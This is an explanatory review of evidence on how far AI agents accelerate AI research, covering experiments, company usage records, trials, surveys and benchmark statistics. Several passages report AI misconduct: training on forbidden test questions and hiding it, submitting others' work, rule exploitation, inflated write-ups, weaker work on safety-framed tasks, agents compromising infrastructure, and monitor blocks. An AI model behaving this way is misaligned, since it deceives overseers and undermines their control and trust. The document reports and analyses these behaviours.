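In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research questions without using a numerical score. The questions came from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. One was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike what it was designed for. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The researchers who had written the original paper on each question then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers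 would.

The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the researchers rated both papers clear rejections, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

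The agents' first hypotheses were close to the authors' own. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on ambitious hypotheses too early, and presented weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly found serious faults in the drafts, including many that the human experts later raised, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

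Two papers are a very small sample. The graders may also have been biased, because they knew an AI had written the submissions and they had their own answers to the same questions, but bias probably does not explain scores this low. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

### Why some results are superhuman and others near zero

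A clear score to improve probably helps an agent a great deal, but it is not enough by itself, so it doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Kirgis and colleagues point out that most earlier successes, including Anthropic's supervision study, had an automatic grader, and their own agents failed without one. But Epoch's agents made little progress even with a clear score and thousands of hours of computing. RSI Bench also grades its pretraining tasks automatically.

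How quickly and reliably an agent can measure its progress seems to matter as well. Timing a short program takes little time and gives nearly the same answer each time. Comparing two ways of training a model takes much longer, and the random difference between two runs can be as large as the effect the agent is looking for. Suppose one method is better than another by one standard deviation of that random variation. To get a difference of twice its standard error, the agent needs n runs of each method such that

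2 × √(2/n) = 1

This gives n = 8, or 16 runs in all. At one chip-hour per run, a single comparison would exceed the budget of an RSI Bench task. This may partly explain why agents do much better at speeding up code than at pretraining. But none of these studies varied the feedback while keeping the task the same, so the evidence comes from comparing very different tasks.

The largest gains owe much of their size to starting points that were easy to improve. Anthropic says this about its 52-fold speed-up, and the first ten points or so on PostTrainBench require little more than teaching a model to format its answers. By contrast, Epoch's agents had to beat a strong method, and pretraining recipes already contain years of work by many researchers. But people with a new idea can still find large improvements in code that others have worked on, as they did with the Muon optimizer.

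The agents in these experiments seldom produced a new idea. Prime Intellect's best runs combined known methods. On PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with worked examples, and only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second step. Combining known methods well can still be valuable. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a routine used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task said its approach was similar to the best human entries "but executed better".

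Epoch's follow-up shows that a lack of ideas is only part of the problem. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering its details. Astra built its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 did not match the original even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The models also had trouble making a good idea work and recognising when a bad result came from a flawed test rather than a flawed idea. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had the same difficulty.

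Many agents also stopped with time and money left. Those in the Kirgis study spent less than half of their budget for model use, even though they could see how much remained. On PostTrainBench, some models usually finished within two or three of their ten hours. Within each harness, longer runs tended to score higher, but that may be because runs that are going well last longer, so making an agent continue might not help. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and an extra day did not rescue either of the papers in the Kirgis study. Agents may therefore stop early partly because they have no promising next step.

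Shortcuts make the scores themselves harder to trust. The rules of PostTrainBench forbid training on the test questions, yet an AI judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, for this in 12 of 84 runs. In one case the agent had renamed functions in the copied problems, apparently to hide where they came from. Another model, Kimi K2.5, failed to train anything useful and handed in the developers' finished version instead. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar mixture in a contest to train an image classifier quickly: Claude Fable 5 produced a leading result and also exploited gaps in the rules. ("SOTA" stands for state of the art.)

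When the judge flagged a run for cheating, Rank and colleagues gave it the untrained model's score. This lowered the agent's average, but undetected cheating could still raise it. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code to reproduce every result. This is weak evidence because there were only a handful of runs, but a numerical target may itself encourage shortcuts.

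A score can also understate what a model is able to do. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work when researchers framed a task as safety research.

All these experiments are tiny compared with training a frontier model. OpenRSI, an open research group, is planning larger ones, including a pretraining task that would use 18,432 H100-hours per run, more than 1,500 times the maximum on RSI Bench. With that much compute, an agent could check whether a method that works on a small model also works on a larger one, which was a problem for the result of Anthropic's supervision study. The agent would also have to choose its experiments more carefully, because each mistake could waste thousands of chip-hours.

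## Company records of how much AI work goes into new models

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their records of what their staff hand to AI agents every day. These records cover real work, whereas experiments use tasks set up for the purpose. Google DeepMind's figures for AlphaEvolve are not comparable, because they measure how much computing particular discoveries save, not how much of the staff's work AI does.

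### How much code Claude writes

The simplest measure is the share of new code that a model wrote. Anthropic counts the lines its staff merge (add to the company's shared production code) and traces which of them came from Claude. Claude's share rose from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. The tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and the other lines include code that ordinary programs generate, so people probably wrote well under 20%. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated Claude's share at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

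A second measure is the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day, which stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Together, the two figures imply that most of Claude's code is additional to what engineers used to write. If an engineer's daily output in 2024 was 1 unit, it is now 8, of which Claude wrote more than 6.4. At most 1 of Claude's units can have replaced code that engineers used to write themselves. Engineers may still type about as much as before, or hardly anything, depending on how much of the remaining code (less than 1.6 units) is automatically generated or untraced.

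Some of the extra code is useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists it among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save anyone four years of work.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If a model writes 300 lines to do what an engineer would do in 100, the line count triples but the work done is the same. Code volume has also grown sharply elsewhere. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was on course for about 14 billion in 2026. Some of that growth presumably comes from new users, but few people would conclude that programmers' total output has risen 14-fold.

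### How often agents finish the job

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI sorts the tasks its researchers delegate to agents by how long a person would need for them, and estimates what share the agents complete without human intervention. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

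The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and people tend to hand over tasks they expect agents to complete. It therefore doesn't mean that agents can do 46% of all research tasks, even counting only tasks of that length.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Udinmwen reported 79% success on monitoring tasks and 25% on complex inference coding tasks. A team that delegated one monitoring task for every nine of these coding tasks would have a success rate of about 30%. If it later delegated equal numbers of each, its rate would rise to 52% with the same agents. OpenAI's mix did change, so better agents and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the rise, and the overall rates do not separate the two.

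Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty and counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. At the hardest level, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

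These rates can also change for reasons unrelated to skill. Engineers who trust Claude more may give it harder problems, which lowers the rate. They may also stop writing detailed instructions for ordinary jobs, and easy jobs with vague descriptions could then be counted as open-ended, which raises the rate for that category. But a great many jobs would have to be miscounted this way to raise the rate from 26% to 76%, and Anthropic says staff have been correcting Claude less and less for a year at every level of difficulty. So the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

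Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% don't show which company has the better agents, because one company sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and the other by how long they would take a person.

### How much the agents run

OpenAI has also published how heavily its researchers use agents, measured by what an outside customer would pay at list prices. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth used over $7,000. By October the median was $2,400. This roughly fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI does not disclose what running the agents costs it.

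OpenAI also measures use by running time, in "agent-workdays" of eight hours of one agent running. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. In October the average was 5.7 per researcher per day. An agent that repeats a failed experiment all night adds as much to this total as one that spends the night solving the problem. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

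OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median AI use in the company's research department in June 2026 was 56 times its November 2025 level. No published success rate has risen nearly as much.

Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any other time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company had much more computing power by then, which could have produced the increase without help from agents.

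Some OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions moved. This record is more modest than others but easier to interpret, because counting posts doesn't require grading answers or pricing tokens. The decline is good evidence that agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting, a small but irritating part of research.

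None of these figures accounts for the problems that agents cause. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed measures that every leading developer could publish. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

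Anthropic measures how much of its work AI does on a scale based on one by Epoch AI. At the level "AI collaborates", people and AI share the task. At "AI leads", a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or above, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously, according to Yang Chen (杨宸) in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

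The index weights each task by human working time, so a week-long task counts for more than an hour-long one. If the weights reflect how long the work took before AI, the 26% limits the gain from the tasks Claude leads. If those tasks took no human time at all, staff would still have 74% of their old work to do, so they could get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much in total. Any larger speed-up would have to come from the tasks on which Claude only collaborates. The real gain from the tasks Claude leads is smaller, because supervising it takes time.

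About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at once in August. The company analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents and found that automatic monitors had blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Yang Chen notes that the block rate is not an error rate. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the monitors rarely detect it.

Anthropic published figures on how it used its computing power during one week in July. Safety work received about 6% of the computing for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI itself was driving. One week of data is little evidence of a trend, and the figures will be more useful if Anthropic repeats the measurement with the same definitions.

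### Whether Claude picks better next steps than researchers

Most of these records cover AI carrying out work that someone else chose. Anthropic also tested how well AI decides what to try next in an investigation, which is a small part of research judgment.

The company reviewed real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that proved unhelpful. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point, and each proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's were judged better 64%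 of the time.

Anthropic then ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models won only about 20% of those.

Selection can produce a gap like this even if people and models are equally good. If the quality of both sides' proposals varies at random over the same range, the model wins half the time overall. But if we count only the moments when the researcher's proposal fell in the worse half of the range, the model wins 75% of the time, because its own proposals still come from the whole range. When the researcher's proposal fell in the better half, the model wins 25% of the time.

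Claude's 64% and 20% are both lower than that. Real moments also differ in difficulty, and a hard moment trips up people and models alike, which would pull both figures towards 50%. But for an equally good model the two would still average 50% if the halves were the same size, and Claude's average 42%. More generally, if researchers go astray at a fraction q of moments, Claude's overall rate of wins is

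0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This reaches 50% only when q is about 0.68, so on these numbers Claude would be the better judge overall only if researchers went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. The calculation is rough because it leaves out the middling moments and because the 20% describes the models as a group, so Mythos Preview may have done somewhat better. Still, it suggests the opposite of what the 64% suggests on its own.

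Anthropic acknowledges that the test is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment, and presents the 129 moments as a way to compare models over time. They are better suited to that use because every model faced the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is about twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent samples, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

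However, researchers were probably working with Opus 4.5 in some of these sessions, and if a detour happened despite its help, Opus 4.5 would likely miss it again. The selection may therefore have put the older model at a disadvantage and exaggerated the improvement.

Anthropic's essay gives the 64% its own chart but puts the 20% in a footnote, so the qualification was easy to miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described the moments as "difficult junctures" without mentioning that Anthropic had chosen them because the researcher went wrong.

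### When models grade models

A Claude judge decided which next step was better. Claude also decides whether Claude Code sessions succeed, and it produced some of the ratings behind the 26% figure. OpenAI likewise uses an agent to classify whether its agents' tasks succeeded. The companies have hardly any alternative, since people could read only a small sample of this many sessions.

A judge's errors do limited harm to a trend if the error rate is steady, but more if it changes. Suppose agents succeed half the time, and the judge recognises every success but also passes 10% of the failures. The measured success rate is 55%. If a newer agent fails just as often but describes its failures more convincingly, the judge might pass 40% of them, and the measured rate would rise to 70% without any improvement. This is a realistic worry because the agents in Epoch AI's experiment made their methods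 look better than they were when writing them up.

The test on 127 strong moments was partly a check for such bias. The judge mostly didn't choose Claude's proposals there, so it doesn't always prefer them, but it could still have a moderate preference that decides close cases. The judge also knew how each session ended, which makes a researcher's failed idea look worse than it did at the time.

OpenAI's September analysis reduced the problem by leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. But that also leaves out much of the work where research judgment matters most, because it may take months to establish that an idea is unpromising, whereas it is easy to check whether a crashed job runs again. Anthropic's rule about corrections adds some human evidence, since a user who objects has noticed a fault. But a session still looks successful if the user doesn't notice the fault, or gives up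 and fixes it later. The most useful addition to either company's record would be a random sample of sessions graded by experts who hadn't seen the model's verdict, repeated for each new model.

### Why more output may not mean faster progress

A task is only one step in making a model, even when success at it is graded perfectly. As with AlphaEvolve's faster routines, the time the other steps take limits how much is gained by speeding up one step. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If engineers spent 40% of their time writing code and now do it eight times as fast, coding takes 5% of the old total and the other work still takes 60%. The whole job takes 65% of the old time, so it is about 1.5 times as fast.

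Extra code can also slow the remaining parts of the work. An engineer who used to spend a tenth of the day reviewing colleagues' code would need eight tenths to review eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

The company's answer is an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so the reviewer is an improvement over human review alone. However, a test on known bugs does not count false alarms, which someone has to investigate.

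The source of the important ideas may matter more than any of these volumes. Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, The Rundown AI reports. If that is accurate, it is a bigger change than another doubling of agent use, because agents in controlled experiments have done worst at generating such insights. But "helped generate" could mean anything from proposing an original idea to running a good literature search.

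Both companies sell the agents whose usefulness they are reporting, so they have a commercial reason to publish high numbers. When OpenAI released its September report, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also published a warning about the dangers of accelerating progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Evidence of rapid automation strengthens the case for those measures, which gives the companies another reason to publish it. The companies have also published unflattering results, including the 25% success rate and the 20% in Anthropic's footnote, which makes the records more credible than advertising.

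Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could check the grading of sessions and the definitions behind the 26%. How much the public learns will also depend on what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic redacted details from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying they could help competitors.

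## Surveys and trials of how much AI speeds up researchers

Company records show how much agents do, but not how long the same work would have taken without them. A randomised trial can estimate this, because chance decides which tasks people do with AI and which without. METR ran one with software developers between February and June 2025.

### A trial with experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without,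 at about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but a speed-up is unlikely. Experts who saw the study design in advance also expected AI to save time. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

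The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6 both with and without AI), so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how using AI would affect the time a task took.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code. They also knew their projects very well. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions that the AI did not follow. Becker and colleagues say that AI could be a great help on a small new program or in unfamiliar code.

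The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it isn't evidence that the agents of late 2026 slow anyone down. A single study of 16 people found the gap of about 39 percentage points between felt and measured speed. That gap may have outlasted the slowdown, because people still have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

### Why the follow-up was harder to run

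In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

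A growing share of developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR offered $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. It had offered $150 in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

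A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Over all ten, AI saves 31%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, it will measure 10%. This happened to some extent in the first trial too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that some tasks had seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

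Timing the work had also become harder. When a developer starts an agent on one job and turns to another while it runs, it isn't obvious how long the first job took.

METR (2026) thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and a comparison group gets harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

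### What researchers say about their own output

Surveys don't need a comparison group, and companies can use them to ask about models they haven't released. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic asked about "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", presumably to exclude work that people did only because AI had made it easy.

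Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties or their own biases. It cites METR's research on overestimates, but still finds the overall claim plausible. The poll was at least much larger than the survey of 16 staff Anthropic had used to judge an earlier model, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

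Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was more doubtful. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he put the real figure at about 1.55, with low confidence. One difficulty is that "four times as productive" can mean several things. It could mean that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having every employee think, write and hold meetings at four times the normal speed. It could mean that AI is as valuable as having four times as many employees, which would help less because a larger staff has to coordinate. Or it could mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Greenblatt prefers the first definition, which is one way to define labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the work a researcher gets done in a given time.

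*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic employees informally estimated an uplift of about 12 times with the company's internal models. This doesn't establish that uplift had tripled since March, because the 130-person poll and these informal estimates are not comparable. Cotra notes that 12 is close to a separate, very uncertain estimate of about 10, calculated from how much faster Anthropic's models seem to be improving. Cotra defines an uplift of 10 as every researcher getting ten days of work done each day, which Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved by hiring any number of people.

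### Why these estimates can mislead

Survey respondents don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they have to guess how long it would have taken the other way. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, even though they had just spent weeks alternating between working with and without it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and people may easily mistake less effort for less time.

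The wording of the question also changes the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times faster. When asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the same people gave lower answers, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

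Work that people would not otherwise have done may account for much of the difference. METR gives the example of someone who spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on normal work and four hours building a website with AI. If the website would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's work would have taken

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks

without AI. This person can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But AI didn't speed up the normal work at all, and if the website is of little use, the week produced slightly less of value than a week without AI. The wording of Anthropic's poll should have reduced this problem, provided that respondents remembered which projects they would have chosen anyway.

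Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR was able to look at the public work of two of these respondents and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so people with unusual views about AI could be overrepresented. The survey is stronger evidence that answers depend on the question asked than evidence of the typical gain.

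### From a faster task to a faster project

Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up one task is a poor guide to how much it speeds up a whole project. Suppose a project takes 20 working days, including eight writing code and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding four times as fast but the researcher needs an extra day to check the code, the project still takes 15 days, only about 1.3 times as fast.

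A researcher can start another project during the five days of waiting, or choose projects that need more code and less of everything else. Total output can therefore rise more than the speed of any one project. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate this from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024. In the simplest version of the calculation, labour uplift is

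U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that extra code is worth less and less if the other work doesn't grow with it, but is never worthless. It also assumes that AI does nothing to speed up the other work.

A strict bottleneck would give a lower figure. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work took half the time, output could at most double however fast the coding became. Kwa rejects this model because code output would then have at most doubled too, and Anthropic's rose eightfold. This argument assumes that people write code only when the research needs it, but Kwa's own colleagues at METR use AI to write plenty of code that they would never have written by hand. In one case,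 someone redid a project's entire statistical method just for a sanity check.

AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by a factor in the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. That estimate is well below the poll's 4 and above Greenblatt's 1.55, but it still partly depends on what staff believe, because staff who overrate AI-written code will also produce too much of it.

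A high labour uplift would speed up AI progress by a smaller factor. Faster researchers don't get more chips to run their experiments on, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt estimated that an uplift of 4 would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. They found seven of the participants through publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

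Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which coding assistants gradually take on more of the work until they can do research alone. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. This expectation fits well with the later experiments in which agents did all the engineering but reviewers rejected the papers they wrote.

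The participants disagreed about how soon this would happen and what stood in the way. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher planned around the rule that the length of software task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every four months. On that schedule, five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours around the spring of 2027. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the whole field, but expected AI to find significantly better ways of pretraining within a year or two. Some of the disagreement about timing is therefore about which milestone counts.

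It is hard to know which group to trust more. Company researchers work closest to the newest models and have watched earlier arguments against expecting rapid progress fail. But the companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and they have a motive to impress investors. Academics told Field and colleagues that their culture rewards scepticism, and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crackpot. The study had 25 participants, chosen partly by recommendation, so its counts don't show how common any view is among AI researchers in general.

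Interviews can suggest where to look for a bottleneck, and they sometimes produce forecasts specific enough to check, but they can't measure how much AI speeds up research. The company researcher's rule implied that models would handle tasks of about five hours by April 2026. According to Anthropic's essay, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, so even this confident forecast was too low, at least for software tasks.

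Another participant, a researcher at a nonprofit, wanted frontier companies to measure uplift directly. METR recommends that companies using surveys in the meantime ask about the value of the work instead of its speed, and ask managers or people who study productivity before asking the researchers themselves. It also wants to resurvey the same people over time. The median respondent to its 2026 survey predicted that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, compared with 2 in March 2026.

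## Statistical studies of when benchmarks stop separating models

Trials and surveys measure how fast researchers work. To find out whether models are also improving faster, we have to compare their benchmark scores, which works only while the scores differ by more than chance. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked how many popular benchmarks still meet this condition. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They mostly kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards (public tables of model scores), then added a few to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60.

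### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, in which the best models' scores are crowded together near the ceiling, from stagnation, in which they are just as crowded but far below it. When a benchmark stagnates, the models may all be failing the same hard problems, or the test may be too noisy to show how they differ, but a better model could still pull ahead. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that later ended.

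In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. They noted that a record score can stop rising because the technology has stalled, because researchers have lost interest, or because nobody can score any higher. They sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. In 460 the record kept growing, in 378 it rose early and then flattened, and in 241 it stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

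Anyone who looked at one of those 241 curves before the jump could have mistaken the flat stretch for a ceiling. But Ott and colleagues estimated that their source contained only about a third of all record results, so some flat stretches may just reflect missing data. They also rescaled every curve to the same height, so a "jump" may have been only a few points.

### The saturation index

To measure how crowded the top of a leaderboard is, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. A score is an average over a limited set of questions, and a different set would have given a slightly different score. If the two scores are s₁ and s₅ (as fractions) and the test has an effective size of m items, the standard error of the gap is

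SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m)

The saturation index S then follows from the size of the gap in standard errors, R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low if S is between 0.01 and 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high above 0.9.

Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items, n, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20. The usual choice would be n itself.

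If the best model scores 90% on a 400-item test and the fifth scores 88%, the standard error is √((0.09 + 0.1056)/20), or about 10 percentage points. The two-point gap gives an R of 0.20 and an S of about 0.96, which is very high saturation. With the same scores on a 10,000-item test, m would be 100 instead of 20, and S would be about 0.82. With scores of 60% and 30% on a 400-item test, the gap is two standard errors and S is only about 0.02.

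### How much depends on the assumed noise

If m is the full item count, S in the first example falls from 0.96 to about 0.44, which is only moderate saturation. The scores are the same, so the saturation rating depends on a modelling choice. The same change would lower S on any benchmark where the first and fifth models don't tie.

Five of the study's examples show how much the values can change. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, LiveBench has a regularly updated mix of questions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level academic questions.

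| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth model (points) | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

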